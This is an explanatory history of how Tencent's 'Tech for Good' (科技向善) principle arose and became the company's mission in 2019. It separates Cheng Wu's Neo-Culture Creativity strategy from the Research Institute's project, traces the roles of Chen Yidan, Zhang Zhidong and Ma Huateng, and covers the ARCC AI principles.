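# Cheng Wu and the origins of Tencent's "Tech for Good" (科技向善)

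## Cheng Wu's role at Tencent and what he launched in 2018

Tech for Good (科技向善, literally "technology toward good") is a principle that Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind the messaging app WeChat, began promoting in 2017 and 2018 and made part of its mission in November 2019. It means that people should use technology well and avoid misusing it. Tencent Research Institute, the company's in-house policy and social research body, gives a short English version on its *Tech for Good* web page: "Develop and use technology for a good rather than bad purpose."

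In April 2018, Cheng Wu (程武), then a Tencent vice president and head of its film studio, presented Neo-Culture Creativity (新文创), a strategy for the company's culture businesses. The sources credit other people with Tech for Good. *Jason 个人信息* (CUHK Law, 2026), a biographical sheet from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, says Si Xiao, the head of the Research Institute, started the project. Several of Tencent's co-founders also publicly argued for the idea.

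Tencent turned twenty in November 2018. Its revenue the year before was about 36 billion US dollars, and more than a billion people used WeChat every day. But its share price fell by more than 24% in 2018, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2019), as investors worried about slowing growth in mobile games. On 30 September the company reorganised itself around cloud and business services. Besides WeChat, games and cloud, Huanqiu listed retail technology, finance and Neo-Culture Creativity as the businesses that mattered to Tencent's future. Neo-Culture Creativity, which was Cheng's strategy, was therefore fairly important within the company, but it was separate from Tech for Good.

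### Career and names

Cheng is from Beijing and entered Tsinghua University in 1992 to study theoretical physics, according to *Young Talents in Shanghai* (Cang, 2020), a profile on the business news service Yicai. He then spent more than ten years as a manager at foreign companies, including Procter & Gamble, Pepsi and Google, and joined Tencent in 2009. Cang describes him as influential in creating Tencent's comics, film and e-sports businesses. Cheng also holds an executive MBA from Washington University, according to the author's note to his January 2021 magazine essay, *Using Technology and Culture to Create New Hope*.

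His other main post was at China Literature, an online publisher of serial novels that Tencent controls. He sat on its board as a non-executive director from November 2014 to October 2017. In August 2018 he took charge of its purchase of New Classics Media, a Beijing film and television producer, which gave the publisher a way to turn its novels into screen drama. He became China Literature's chief executive on 27 April 2020. Caixin's *China Literature Replaces Founding Managers With Team of Tencent Executives* (2020) reports that Cheng and a second Tencent executive, Hou Xiaonan, replaced four senior managers, including Wu Wenhui, who had founded the pioneering novel site Qidian.com, and his co-chief executive. Cheng said that summer that he planned to stay until he retired.

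Wu stayed three years. He gave up the Tencent vice-presidency first, as Ding (2022) reported in *Two Tencent Vice Presidents Step Down* on 1 July 2022, when the company was cutting costs and laying off staff. He kept his posts at China Literature and the film studio. He left as chief executive of China Literature on 10 May 2023, aged 49. The company's official notice, *Resignation of Executive Director and Change of Chief Executive Officer* (2023), attributes his resignation to a change in his "personal life plan" and says that he had no disagreement with the board and would stay on as a consultant. Dou (2023), in *Tencent's China Literature Falls After Naming Second CEO in Three Years*, noted that the company's net profit had fallen by 67% in 2022, but no one has shown that the results were connected to his departure. It is less clear when he left Tencent Pictures. *Wu Cheng*, an entry on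 the investor-data site Zonebourse, gives 2022, while Ding reported that he was still running the studio that July.

English sources give him several names. His Chinese name, 程武, is Cheng Wu, with the family name Cheng first. Tencent's English press office reversed the order to "Wu Cheng" and then shortened it sometimes to "Cheng" and sometimes to "Wu", which is confusing because Wu Wenhui spoke at the same event. He also goes by Edward Cheng in English, and the posts listed under each name show that they refer to the same person. Webb-site's corporate database entry *China Literature Limited 閱文集團* lists "Cheng, Wu 程武" as chief executive from April 2020, and the note under the 2021 essay gives "Edward Cheng" the same job, along with his role at Tencent Pictures and the vice-presidency.

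### From pan-entertainment to Neo-Culture Creativity

Cheng set out to replace Tencent's pan-entertainment (泛娱乐) strategy, under which the company developed one story or character across novels, comics, games, film and television. Tencent owned or licensed the rights to the story, known in the trade as intellectual property (IP), and each new format could bring in another audience and another source of income. The company added comics in 2012, literature in 2013, film in 2015 and e-sports in 2016.

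By 2018 pan-entertainment was working on a large scale. Tencent's literature arm had licensed more than 100 works for adaptation in 2017, and its income from such rights grew by 48% that year. *The King's Avatar*, an animated series based on an online novel, drew 1.1 billion streams in its first season. Cheng argued that thinking in terms of IP was no longer enough, because the whole industry had learned to do it.

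He made the case at UP2018, a two-day conference in Beijing. In its press release, Tencent (2018) dates his speech to 23 April, when the separate businesses announced their plans, but says it introduced the thinking behind the strategy on 22 April, at a summit for guests from the film, television and games industries. *Tencent Eyes Entertainment Expansion with "Neo-Culture Creativity" Strategy* (2018), in the culture magazine RADII, dates the conference to the 22nd. Forbes China's *2021 Tengyun Summit has come to a successful conclusion* (2021), an account of a later event, dates his first use of the concept to March 2018. These dates can all be right if he raised the idea in March and formally launched it in April.

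The new strategy had two core points. First, Tencent would build up the value of a story more systematically, and RADII makes clear that this meant its cultural value. Second, it would improve how it created IP by working with a wider range of partners, cultural resources and creative methods. Cheng linked the two by claiming that a story with some cultural weight should last longer and sell better, and that commercial success should in turn carry the culture to more people.

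He then broke this down into five pieces of advice, four of them versions of things Tencent already did:

- judge IP by a new standard that counts culture as well as industry;
- connect with more kinds of cultural institutions and communities;
- build richer digital experiences that join several formats;
- watch new technology and prepare for it;
- be patient.

Cheng also called for patience, saying that "culture is a product of time" and that even a single good work takes years. This is useful advice for a company whose games make money quickly, although he didn't quantify it. Tencent's release includes no measure of cultural value and no rule for what to do when a story with little cultural merit promises a large profit. Its central claim, that cultural and commercial value reinforce each other, is therefore a hope that would be hard to check.

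Five businesses then announced their plans under the new name.

| Business | Commercial plans | Cultural side |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Pictures | 15 film and television titles for 2018, a distribution subsidiary, a new *Terminator* film with Skydance Media | A "Stories from the East" series |
| Tencent Comic | Comics of Jin Yong's martial-arts novels, mobile games from two existing comics | A comic on the history of Dunhuang, the Silk Road site with painted Buddhist caves |
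| Tencent Literature | Screen, comic and game adaptations of online novels | Translations for readers abroad |
| Penguin e-Sports | Fixed places for teams in its two main leagues, a plan for e-sports cities | Links between tournaments and regional culture |
| Tencent Games | A full list of new products | Games about traditional crafts, a digital library of traditional games, better parental controls |

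Most of the commercial plans would have fitted pan-entertainment without any change, and one, a *Terminator* film, had no obvious connection to Chinese culture. The new element is mostly in the right-hand column, where the strategy gave a name to work that had already begun. Tencent had been working with the Palace Museum in Beijing since July 2016 and on the Great Wall since the same year. It had signed its agreement with the Dunhuang Academy, which looks after the caves, on 29 December 2017. These partnerships had been peripheral to Tencent's entertainment business, but in April 2018 Cheng presented them as a reason for having that business.

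Tencent still had commercial aims. The China Daily reporter He (2018) wrote that June in *Tencent fortifies cultural focus, content creation* that the company believed content could create long-term value and get its users hooked. Getting users hooked fits a little awkwardly with a principle about the good use of technology.

### "Technology + culture" and Tech for Good

Neither the press release nor RADII's account of the conference contains the phrase "Tech for Good". The release does use another slogan, describing Tencent as a "Technology + Culture" company, and Cheng's work fell under culture. Tencent's annual WE Summit, held since 2013, covered science and innovation. UP2018 was the showcase for culture, and Neo-Culture Creativity supplied its content.

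Tencent's report on its social responsibility in 2018, *腾讯二十 向善而行* (2019, roughly "Tencent at twenty, moving toward good"), links the two slogans. It presents technology and culture as the two "drivers" of everything the company does for society. Tencent wrote that after the September reorganisation it would use "technology + culture" to connect with the vision and mission of Tech for Good. The culture chapter opens by calling the use of new technology to help the culture industry a concrete expression of Tech for Good in the field of culture and thought. It also records the move from pan-entertainment to Neo-Culture Creativity, and describes the new strategy as one that puts cultural and social value first. In April 2018, Cheng had instead paired cultural value with industrial value, saying that each supported the other.

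In that chapter, Tencent quotes Cheng as saying that the participatory nature of digital technology gives ordinary people an unprecedented chance to get close to traditional culture and opens new ways of passing it on. He does not use the phrase 科技向善 in the quotation. The link between his field and the principle comes from the chapter's introduction.

The Dunhuang programme, one of the chapter's main examples, gives some idea of what the claim covered in practice. In June 2018 Tencent and the Dunhuang Academy began recruiting "digital supporters", a modern version of the donors who once paid for the cave paintings. People who opened an interactive page on their phones received one of more than 30 details from the murals, with an explanation and a piece of advice in modern language. Players of the mobile game *Honor of Kings* could dress a character in clothes modelled on those of the flying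 figures in the paintings. In September, as Tencent (2018) announced, musicians performed old Dunhuang music at a concert with the Shanghai Conservatory. The programme plausibly brought the caves to people who would never have visited them, and it was also good publicity for the game.

The culture strategy overlapped in one place with the harder half of Tech for Good, which concerned misuse. At UP2018 in April, Li Gao, vice president of Tencent Games, talked about upgrading parental controls so that parents could limit how their children played and also talk with them about it. Ma Huateng, Tencent's co-founder and chief executive, later cited the company's system for protecting young players as an example of the Tech for Good principle of using technology well and avoiding its abuse. The same product could therefore count as both Neo-Culture Creativity and Tech for Good. Cheng's own points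 at UP2018 were about making better stories.

### What Cheng wrote later

Readers would expect Cheng to discuss Tech for Good in his 2021 essay, because the principle had by then been part of Tencent's mission for over a year and the essay was about how technology could help people in a difficult time. He wrote it during the COVID-19 pandemic for an international magazine on the humanities, arts and society, and argued that culture supported by technology "may be the best antidote" to anxiety.

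His first example is the Mogao Caves Cloud Museum, a small program inside WeChat and the messaging service QQ that Tencent built with the Dunhuang Academy. It sends users a digitised mural and its Buddhist fable every day. Users can also record voices for short animations made from the cave paintings, alone or with family and friends, and share them. Cheng recorded one as the storyteller in a fable about good and evil. The program had drawn more than 21 million visits by the time he wrote.

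Another example is a July 2020 update to *Honor of Kings* that added stories from the Three Kingdoms period of the third century. The developers consulted experts on the period's politics, geography, town planning and daily life. One of them, the historian Ge Jianxiong, held that games should be true to historical values without being confined to historical facts, and that a game had to be entertaining first. For Cheng, the update showed that a modern medium could interest young people in traditional culture. He also discussed *Joy of Life*, a television series adapted from an online novel, which is a straightforward example of pan-entertainment with a cultural interpretation added.

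Cheng concludes that technology and culture should "enrich and empower each other", with technology bringing old stories to a new audience and culture giving technology a meaning it would not have alone. This overlaps with the hopeful side of Tech for Good, as does his aim that Tencent's games should have a positive influence on people's lives. But he never writes "Tech for Good", and he says almost nothing about harm. His examples are all successes, and he does not mention children who play too much, false information or the loss of privacy, although Tencent's own texts on the principle dealt with such problems. The omission of the phrase proves little by itself, since he was writing to explain Neo-Culture Creativity, a strategy he names several times. Still, if he had launched Tech for Good, he could easily have mentioned it here.

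Cheng came closest to the idea of Tech for Good later in 2021, at the Tengyun Summit in Shanghai, hosted by Tencent and China Literature. He described Neo-Culture Creativity's familiar aim of telling Chinese stories from local tradition and its familiar method of creating them openly with partners. He said its purpose was human well-being, which he called both the starting point and the final goal, with technology as one of the means of giving people more power over their lives. Forbes China, whose report survives in a rough English translation, calls him the initiator of Neo-Culture Creativity and does not mention Tech for Good. No speech, interview or article in which Cheng uses the phrase 科技向善 has turned up, in Chinese or in English translation.

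## The first statements of Tech for Good, 2017 to 2018

Tencent publicly launched Tech for Good on 20 January 2018 at T-Meet, a conference at the 751D.Park venue in Beijing, about three months before Cheng presented Neo-Culture Creativity. It presented the idea as a project that offered a shared platform for dialogue, research and action. Tencent's social responsibility report for 2018 records the event without naming a speaker, and gives the project's English name as "Tech for Social Good", with 科技向善 in brackets. The earliest known signed text on the idea is by Tencent co-founder Chen Yidan (陈一丹), who used the phrase in the title of his message in the company's report for 2017.

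### The Research Institute's project

Tencent was concerned about the divide between people who can use digital technology and people who cannot, leaks of private information, and false information. In the report on 2018, it argued that internet companies had to keep the benefits of technology while removing these side effects, so the industry should change how it grew and aim for society's "digital well-being". Tech for Good would set minimum standards and boundaries for new inventions and their uses.

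Tencent also said it wanted a shared platform because it had come to believe that nobody could solve the social problems of technology at the root without help from the whole of society, especially other internet companies. This argument is reasonable for false information, which spreads across many services, but less convincing for privacy, since Tencent decides what data its own products collect. In the pages on Tech for Good, the company described accessible products and online courses as answers to the digital divide, and a fact-checking tool and a medical reference service as answers to false information. It offered nothing there on privacy, although another chapter deals with network security.

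Tencent Research Institute, which ran the project, dates it "From 2017" on its web page, at least a few weeks before the public launch in January 2018. Both dates can be right if staff began work in 2017. But the page doesn't link that year to any event, and the institute may have added the date years later. It has kept updating the page, which now includes a 2025 report on large AI models in finance.

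*Jason Si*, the English half of the Chinese University of Hong Kong's 2026 biographical sheet, is the source for the claim that Si Xiao (司晓) started the project. The Chinese half puts 科技向善 after the project's English name, so this is clearly the same project. The claim is plausible because his institute ran the project, but the source is a career summary from about eight years after the launch that gives no starting date, and Tencent's own account of T-Meet doesn't mention him. He could also have started the project without inventing its name.

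The institute defines Tech for Good in two parts. A company should "fully unleash the potential of new technology to benefit most people". It should also "fulfill social responsibility in product and service", so that people use new technology well and don't misuse it.

A popular product could easily satisfy the first part of the definition and still do harm. A messaging service might be useful to almost everyone but also expose their private conversations. The second part covers such cases. It also ties a company's responsibility to the product itself, so the company could not meet it by giving money to charity. However, the definition has no test for misuse and leaves open who would decide that a product had failed.

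The institute grouped its activities under three headings:

- "Seek Common Ground" covered talks with influential people, surveys and an annual Tech for Good Forum.
- "Initiate Study" meant research on how users behave and how products affect society.
- "Promote Actions" consisted of case studies and a prize called the WeInnovate Award.

The institute also sent a weekly newsletter through its WeChat account. These activities were sensible for a research body, but none of them gave the institute any power to change or stop a Tencent product.

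Some of the talks were fairly blunt about harm. Another version of the Tencent Research Institute's page displays a remark that "most current data scientists have not received sufficient ethical training", along with one about defining online safety for children and their families. Margarita Quihuis, a behaviour designer connected with Stanford University, went further in an undated interview with the institute. She said the early developers of the internet had expected it to reunite families and serve humanitarian ends. They had not looked out for people who would use it as a weapon, so they had not assessed the risk. She argued that software can persuade people, and that an inspiring statesman and a cult leader use the same techniques of persuasion.

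She proposed measuring harm early. Four men designed Twitter, she said, and they did not face the harassment and threats that women do. A team that included women might have built in software to detect harassment as it began. She compared this with cigarettes, whose damage society understood only after waiting decades for the cancers to appear.

The institute also asked her why large internet companies would practise Tech for Good. She cited pressure from governments, through antitrust rules and demands that platforms stop enabling violence, and younger entrepreneurs, who she thought sincerely wanted to do the right thing. She also described a business motive for privacy. Apple was winning loyal customers by promising to protect their data, much as Intel had once used its "Intel Inside" campaign to sell computer chips. But she added that privacy was becoming a luxury because such products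 cost more, which fits poorly with a principle meant to benefit most people.

Quihuis also disagreed with Tencent's talk of bottom lines and boundaries, probably without knowing it. She thought designers should begin by imagining the world they want in five, ten or twenty years, because if they begin with what they don't want, "there is nothing for engineers to build". Her own Twitter example partly contradicts this, since a harassment detector starts from something unwanted, so designers presumably need to consider both what they want and what they don't. Her examples were Twitter, Apple and Intel, and neither she nor the interviewer mentioned a Tencent product.

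### Zhang Zhidong and "product ability"

The Tencent Research Institute printed a line from Tony Zhang at the top of its project page: "「Tech for Good」is product ability". Zhang, whose Chinese name is Zhang Zhidong (张志东), co-founded Tencent and was its chief technology officer until 2014. The line is undated and not linked to a speech, so it doesn't show whether Zhang took up the idea before or after the January launch. His reasons have to be inferred from the definition below it, which requires responsibility "in product and service".

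On that reading, Zhang was treating Tech for Good as a skill that a product team can improve with practice, like making an app fast or easy to use. Designers are then responsible for it while they are designing the product. A charity department usually gets involved later, when people already use the product and have formed habits around it.

A feature on Tencent's donation platform illustrates this well, although nothing connects it with Zhang. In September 2018, during its annual giving campaign, Tencent added a "cooling" step before payment, which showed donors a summary of what the project had disclosed about itself and required them to confirm that they had read it. Most designers try to avoid slowing users down, but Tencent accepted a slight delay in the hope that donors would choose more carefully, which it could not have achieved by giving money itself.

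Zhang's line overlooks incentives, since a team can have an ability and not use it. Game designers may know how to make a game easier to put down but still have revenue targets that depend on people playing for longer. When the institute asked Quihuis whether the biggest challenge was knowing how to do things right or the mindset, she said it was the mindset.

### Chen Yidan's message

Three people wrote opening messages for the Tencent report on 2017: Ma Huateng, the company's president Liu Chiping (刘炽平, also Martin Lau), and Chen. Only Chen used the phrase 科技向善. Liu's title, which translates as "Put social responsibility into every product", came close to Zhang's idea. Ma wrote that Tencent would rather take on more responsibility than let its digital ecosystem suffer more harm. He mentioned Neo-Culture Creativity but not Tech for Good.

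Chen, who held the honorary post of adviser emeritus, signed the piece as a founder of Tencent and of its charitable foundation. Its title roughly means "Tech for Good: using wisdom to connect a new age of intelligence". He began by describing Tencent's reach. Mini programs, small apps that run inside WeChat, had spread into shopping, daily services and government offices within a year of their launch in January 2017.

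He added that greater ability brings greater responsibility. Tencent had met that responsibility by using technology to make industries more efficient and to help charities raise money. He thought this was no longer enough, because technology had become so entangled with society that it was now more than a tool, which made its own rules of conduct increasingly important.

Most of the argument depends on this step. If technology is only a tool, users are to blame for misusing it, and its maker can do good separately through donations. But once a service shapes how people talk, pay, shop and deal with officials, its maker sets some of the conditions they live under. Chen didn't say this explicitly, but it is the natural reason to want rules for the technology as well as for its users.

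He then named two harms. One was a conflict over privacy, since a company can use the same data to improve its service and to intrude on its customers. The other was addiction to technology products and games, a frank admission from a founder of a company that earned so much from games. He wrote that new technology would solve some of these problems, while others needed better "top-level design" (顶层设计), a Chinese policy term for planning a whole system from above.

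That distinction is useful, but Chen did not say which problems belonged on which side, or whether the state, the industry or Tencent should do the planning. On games, he pointed to technical limits on play and a campaign for parents to spend time with their children away from screens. He proposed nothing specific on privacy, and neither did Tencent a year later.

Much of the rest is about good works. Chen listed digital projects for cultural heritage, online government services, and efforts against fraud and rumours, and concluded that concern for the public good had become second nature in Tencent's products. The claim is odd because the next paragraph is about privacy and addiction. He also cited the foundation's rural programme, begun in 2009, as proof that social responsibility takes years of small efforts. He ended with a play on the Chinese word for wisdom, 智慧, linking its two characters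 to intelligence and a discerning heart. He said people should use both to guide technology so that it amplifies the good in human nature.

Chen and the institute both accepted that technology causes harm, and both wanted product teams to deal with it. The institute, however, researched the harm through surveys of users and studies of social effects, which could in principle show that a Tencent product was doing damage. Chen wrote as a philanthropist about what a powerful company owes to society. His evidence was a list of things Tencent had done well, which would look much the same whatever the company's main products were doing to their users. But Chen gave a reason why Tencent had a duty at all, while the institute simply assumed one in its short definition.

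In its report on 2018, Tencent repeated Chen's line about ability and responsibility and wrote again of guiding technology and products to amplify the good in human nature. The company may have borrowed the wording from Chen, or the same staff may have helped draft both reports. By then Chen was calling technology a double-edged sword and saying that social value should guide how people apply it.

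### Who used the phrase first

In his message, Chen described an internal social responsibility award, which Tencent set up in April 2017, as the first call for Tech for Good and a guide to acting on it. No one else from this period claimed to know what came first. If he was right, the idea is more than eight months older than the T-Meet launch.

But Chen wrote this in 2018, since he counted nine years from the rural programme of 2009, and Ma's message in the same report mentions Neo-Culture Creativity, a term that Cheng reportedly first used in March 2018. So Chen was probably writing after the project had made the phrase public. The report's separate description of the award says it was meant to bring social responsibility into the company's daily work, and doesn't use the words 科技向善. Tencent may have used them in April 2017, or Chen may have applied a new name to an award that had the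 same spirit. He did not say that he had coined the phrase himself. His sentence follows a boast that Tencent was the first in its industry to create such an award, so he may have meant that the company was ahead of its rivals.

Pandaily's *Tencent’s Pony Ma Declares Company’s New Mission And Vision Statement*, a later news report on Ma Huateng's adoption of the phrase, has a picture captioned "Tech for Social Good by Tencent Research Institute". The caption links the phrase to the institute, as the other evidence does, but it may only credit the source of the picture. Pandaily also describes the notion as rooted in Chinese philosophies, with good coming from individuals and not enforced by governments. It cites no text for this, and Chen's call for top-level design suggests that he, at least, did not expect individual goodness to be enough.

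The launch on 20 January 2018 and Chen's signed message are the firmest evidence. The institute's role is nearly as well supported, but Si's personal credit depends on the later biography and Zhang's part on one undated line. None of these sources connects the phrase with Cheng or identifies who coined it.

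## How Tech for Good became Tencent's mission, 2018 to 2019

On 20 November 2018, ten months after the Tech for Good project's launch, The Economist published *Tech has the power to help the underprivileged, says Pony Ma* in its annual preview "The World in 2019". In the article, Tencent's chief executive, Ma Huateng, asked whether technology could relieve hardship as well as make comfortable lives easier (Ma, 2018). His first answer was charity. Tencent's yearly giving campaign had raised almost 2.1 billion yuan (309 million US dollars) from 49.5 million people, and WeChat users could turn their daily steps into company donations or read stories aloud for blind listeners. His second answer was health care. Training a doctor in China takes about eight years, and the country has far too few, so he wanted artificial intelligence (AI) to write up reports and examine scans.

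Ma did not use the phrase "Tech for Good" in the English text, and he wrote nothing about harm. But on 17 September he had told an AI conference in Shanghai that criminals were using AI to spread viruses more discreetly and to target particular people with fraud (Xu, 2018, *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum*).

The Chinese journalist Zhou Yu found the Economist article timid. In an essay of July 2019, which Schneider translated in *Tencent Wants to be the Good Guy*, Zhou divided explanations of Tech for Good into charity and "self-examination". Self-examination means that technology companies should solve problems that technology has created, such as online rumours or algorithms that charge loyal customers more. Zhou thought Ma had got no further than charity, which is a little unfair because half of the article is about hospitals. But the distinction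 is useful, because Ma's later statements moved toward self-examination.

Zhou also names Zhang Zhidong, the former chief technology officer, as a speaker at the January 2018 launch. Sun, in *Tencent celebrates 21st anniversary with new corporate philosophy*, likewise credits Zhang with unveiling the phrase in early 2018. Both wrote more than a year later, but together they are much stronger evidence that Zhang publicly launched the phrase than his undated line on the Research Institute's web page is.

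### A change of strategy and a change of values

On 30 September 2018, Tencent reorganised its seven business groups into six. A new Cloud and Smart Industries Group would sell cloud computing, AI and security to governments and other companies, and a Platform and Content Group combined social, mobile and media products. Tencent had commercial reasons to reorganise. Huanqiu reported that ByteDance, a rival whose algorithms choose news and short videos for users, had taken a good deal of the market.

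Tencent now called itself a "digital assistant" to every industry. Ma took that message to carmakers on 18 October, according to Tencent's *Ma Huateng* (2018), a notice about a conference on connected vehicles.

Tencent linked its new strategy to Tech for Good in its social responsibility report for 2018, published in 2019. On the opening page, the company wrote that it had been preparing two "upgrades" in its twentieth year. One was the strategy of being a digital assistant, and the other was a change in values that meant "exploring" Tech for Good as a new dimension of its mission and vision. Pairing them makes sense because a company that runs systems for hospitals and tax offices can do more damage than one that runs a chat service. Tencent came close to giving this reason when it observed that digital technology creates problems as well as convenience, and asked how technology companies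 should behave. But the company's president, Liu Chiping, explained the reorganisation at length in his own message without using the phrase 科技向善.

Ma used it and added a three-part rule that people should use technology well (善用), avoid abusing it (避免滥用) and put an end to malicious use (杜绝恶用). He didn't define the terms, but the Chinese words distinguish two kinds of misuse. 滥用 suggests excessive or careless use, such as a child playing games all night or a company collecting more data than it needs, while 恶用 implies bad intent, as in fraud. In its condensed English edition, Tencent weakened the last part to "avoiding malicious applications".

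Ma's examples did not cover the whole rule. Two were of good uses. Tencent's face recognition had helped police reunite more than 1,000 families with missing relatives in two years, and its designers had made QQ and WeChat easier for disabled people to use. A third, a platform that let parents supervise their children's gaming, dealt with excess. Ma gave no example of stopping malicious use, and he did not discuss whether police use of face recognition might need limits.

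Ma also argued more broadly that digitalisation was the greatest source of social good of the age. If he is right, Tencent does good simply by selling more of its services, which makes the rule less necessary. He was cautious about the status of the phrase, saying, "We hope 'Tech for Good' can become part of Tencent's vision and mission."

### Ma's campaign in the spring of 2019

Ma was also a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. In March 2019 he submitted a proposal there on technology ethics and Tech for Good, with three requests:

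- The state should write ethical guidelines for new technologies, and industries should set up ethics reviews, standards and self-regulating bodies. China should also help to build a common global framework for AI.
- Lawmakers should speed up work on rules for collecting, using and protecting data, punish its abuse, and set safety standards for AI.
- Schools and training programmes should teach technology ethics and digital skills.

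The proposal was the most concrete version of the idea so far. Its first two requests would have bound Tencent's competitors as well as Tencent, which fits the company's long-held position that it could not solve these problems alone. The proposal did not commit Tencent to anything in the meantime.

On 4 May Ma posted a short comment on WeChat about the company's "new vision and mission". Zhou called this the real official announcement and the first time Ma had approved the Research Institute's efforts. The approval mattered because the institute, in Zhou's view, was far from the centre of the company and could not represent it. Pandaily reported that Ma had officially merged Tencent's mission and vision into the single phrase "Tech for Good".

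Two days later, however, Tencent's chief executive again spoke of Tech for Good as a future mission. He told the second Digital China Summit, on 6 May, that he hoped it would become the company's vision and mission. Most of the speech was about growth. By the institute's estimate, the digital economy had reached 29.9 trillion yuan in 2018, a third of China's output. On ethics, he kept the first two parts of his rule but replaced the third, now saying that technology should solve the problems its own development brings.

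Zhou's self-examination sets a higher standard for technology companies than a warning about criminals does. It also suggests that more technology is the cure for a harmful product, when sometimes the cure is to use the product less. The older ending was still in use, however. Azmi (2019), in *No longer a disruptor, Tencent turns sights on industrial internet*, reported on 22 May that Ma was stressing an end to "evil use".

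Si Xiao, the head of the Research Institute, made a more commercial case in the Study Times, a Communist Party newspaper, on 12 June. He described Tech for Good as a duty that technology companies could not shirk, and argued that the first to find solutions would have an advantage in the next round of competition. Zhou asked why Tencent's website still carried the old vision and mission in late July.

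### S.Y. Lau and the AI principles

S.Y. Lau (Seng Yee Lau), a senior executive vice-president who chaired group marketing and global branding, was largely responsible for explaining the idea abroad. In May 2018, a year before he had the slogan "Tech for Good" to use, he told the Associated Press in Paris that the industry needed to pay more attention to privacy and the risks of new technology (Charlton, 2018, *China's Tencent*).

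Lau gave the keynote at the AI Everything Summit in Dubai on 1 May 2019, to an audience of officials, companies and researchers. In *Use of technology must be responsible, benefit the people*, Lau (2019) argued that nobody should settle for "neutral technology". He said the important word in "artificial intelligence" was "artificial", because people make these systems and have to reflect on them and intervene. He called this "Responsible AI" and wanted the whole industry to follow Tech for Good as a code of conduct.

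Nearly all of Lau's evidence was about benefits. Tencent's software located growths in the bowel with 96.93% accuracy, 40% of the users of its tutoring service lived in smaller cities, and a team that included Tencent researchers had come second in a contest to grow cucumbers with AI. These are worthwhile achievements, but none shows Tencent holding back an AI product.

The restraint took the form of four principles, which Lau set out for Chinese readers in an article for Huanqiu (2019) after the summit. Ma had already raised them at the Shanghai conference in September 2018, when he asked whether AI would be "known, controlled, available and reliable", as *Business leaders have their say on AI* (Zhang, 2018) worded it. Si then put the principles into English as ARCC, pronounced "ark", and compared them to Noah's ark. The Tencent Research Institute worked them out in more detail than Lau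 did.

| Principle | Lau's explanation | Requirements the institute added |
|---|---|---|
| Available (可用) | Everyone shares the benefits, so AI does not widen social inequality | Fair algorithms and representative data, with audits or ethics boards as possible checks |
| Reliable (可靠) | Systems repair their own flaws and keep data and products secure | Rigorous testing, defence against attacks, privacy built into the design |
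| Comprehensible (可知) | Algorithms are transparent and people can explain them | Information on a system's purpose and limits, and a right to challenge its decisions |
| Controllable (可控) | AI does not harm individuals or humanity, and someone answers for its decisions | Benefits that substantially outweigh the risks, limits on where people apply AI, precautions for future general AI |

The third principle is the most demanding, because it gives rights to people outside the company, including a right to relief for people harmed by AI. The institute qualified it by allowing different people to receive different amounts of information, with intellectual property as one consideration. A company could therefore keep its code secret and still owe a customer an explanation. The fourth principle depends on a comparison of benefits and risks, but the institute did not say who should make it.

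None of this was binding. The World Economic Forum's *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019), an essay that promotes Ma's principles, places them at the lightest end of a range of rules, alongside social convention and self-regulation and below regulations, criminal law and international treaties. The essay gives Tencent's self-driving cars as an example of reliability, because they covered more than a thousand kilometres on a closed site before Tencent obtained a licence to test them on public roads in Shenzhen. This was a sensible precaution, but the law required the licence, so the example supports regulation as much as ethics.

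Lau was less keen on regulation when he talked to the Financial Times. According to a summary of the interview by WARC, a marketing information service, he traced Tech for Good to the idea that good comes from within the individual and not from government enforcement. He is probably the source of Pandaily's similar remark about Chinese philosophy. Two months earlier, Ma had asked the legislature for laws on data and AI. The two men gave rather different accounts of where Tencent expected goodness to come from, though a company can want both good character and good laws.

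Privacy was the hardest subject for Lau. He said Tencent should hold itself to a standard "above the requirements of the law" and called the European Union's data protection regulation a huge inspiration. In *Tech companies must stop hacking their own users' data for commercial gain*, Sharma reported that Lau also told a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates that the biggest trespassers online were companies that intruded on their own users. WARC noted that the Chinese authorities frequently ask WeChat to censor posts. Lau's standard was about what a company takes for commercial gain and did not cover how Tencent should respond to demands from the state.

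Investors were another foreign audience. Hermes Investment met Tencent in January 2019 and encouraged it to disclose its thinking on business ethics, including AI ethics, in its next report on environmental and social matters. Ma had already asked his four questions in Shanghai, so investors did not start the work on AI, but they may have given Tencent a reason to publicise it.

### "Value for Users, Tech for Good"

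Tencent adopted the phrase on 11 November 2019, its 21st anniversary, as part of a new combined mission and vision, 用户为本，科技向善 ("Value for Users, Tech for Good"). This replaced a mission about improving the quality of life through internet services, which Sun reports had lasted 14 years. Ma and Liu explained the change in an email to staff. Tencent also adopted four values: integrity, proactivity, collaboration and creativity.

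Tencent's public announcement, *Value for Users, Tech for Good* (2019), centers on the claim that technology is a tool and that using it for good is "a conscious choice". Chen Yidan had treated technology as more than a tool in his message for the company's report on 2017. If technology is only a tool, responsibility would seem to rest with whoever uses it. Tencent avoided that conclusion by including itself among those who choose, since as the tool's maker it also decides what the tool makes easy.

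Tencent said it chose "to provide better products and services to users" and to improve their productivity and quality of life. Any company would choose this, and it is close to the mission Tencent was replacing.

The more important commitment was to consider social responsibility in products and services. This had been part of the Research Institute's definition, and it now applied, at least formally, to a company of more than 40,000 people. Yet Tencent put users first, writing that it would "prioritize" their needs and "incorporate the consideration of" social responsibility. The two aims are often compatible, but they conflict when a user wants something harmful, such as another three hours of a game, or enjoys something that harms others, such as sharing a false rumour. Tencent gave no general rule for these cases.

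The announcement was specific about games. Under the heading "Knowing what to do, and what not to do", Tencent called technology a double-edged sword and wrote that its system for limiting children's play had been extended to all its games that year. It said it would shut down any game that failed to integrate the system. This is the announcement's clearest case of a choice that could hurt Tencent's business, because it is the only place where the company accepted that it might have to give up a product.

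The other evidence Tencent cited for its commitment to Tech for Good was its charitable foundation of 2007, its missing-person search after the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake and its annual giving campaign, all of which predate the phrase. The company credited its culture to everyone from the founders to current staff, and did not single out Cheng, Zhang, Si or anyone else as the author of the new mission.

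In its 2019 annual report, Tencent told shareholders that it had adopted Tech for Good as its mission in order to become a more socially responsible company. It has since made Tech for Good the stated basis of its AI policy too. Its current principles for responsible AI begin with a commitment that AI should always serve humanity.

### Why some accounts date the mission to 2018

In a release of 19 April 2021 about its new Sustainable Social Value strategy, Tencent said it had put forward the "Tech for Good mission and vision" in the reorganisation of September 2018. Its social responsibility report on 2018 partly supports this, since one passage on the reorganisation already refers to Tech for Good as a vision and mission. But in the same report Ma only hoped that Tech for Good would become part of Tencent's vision and mission, and he expressed the same hope in May 2019.

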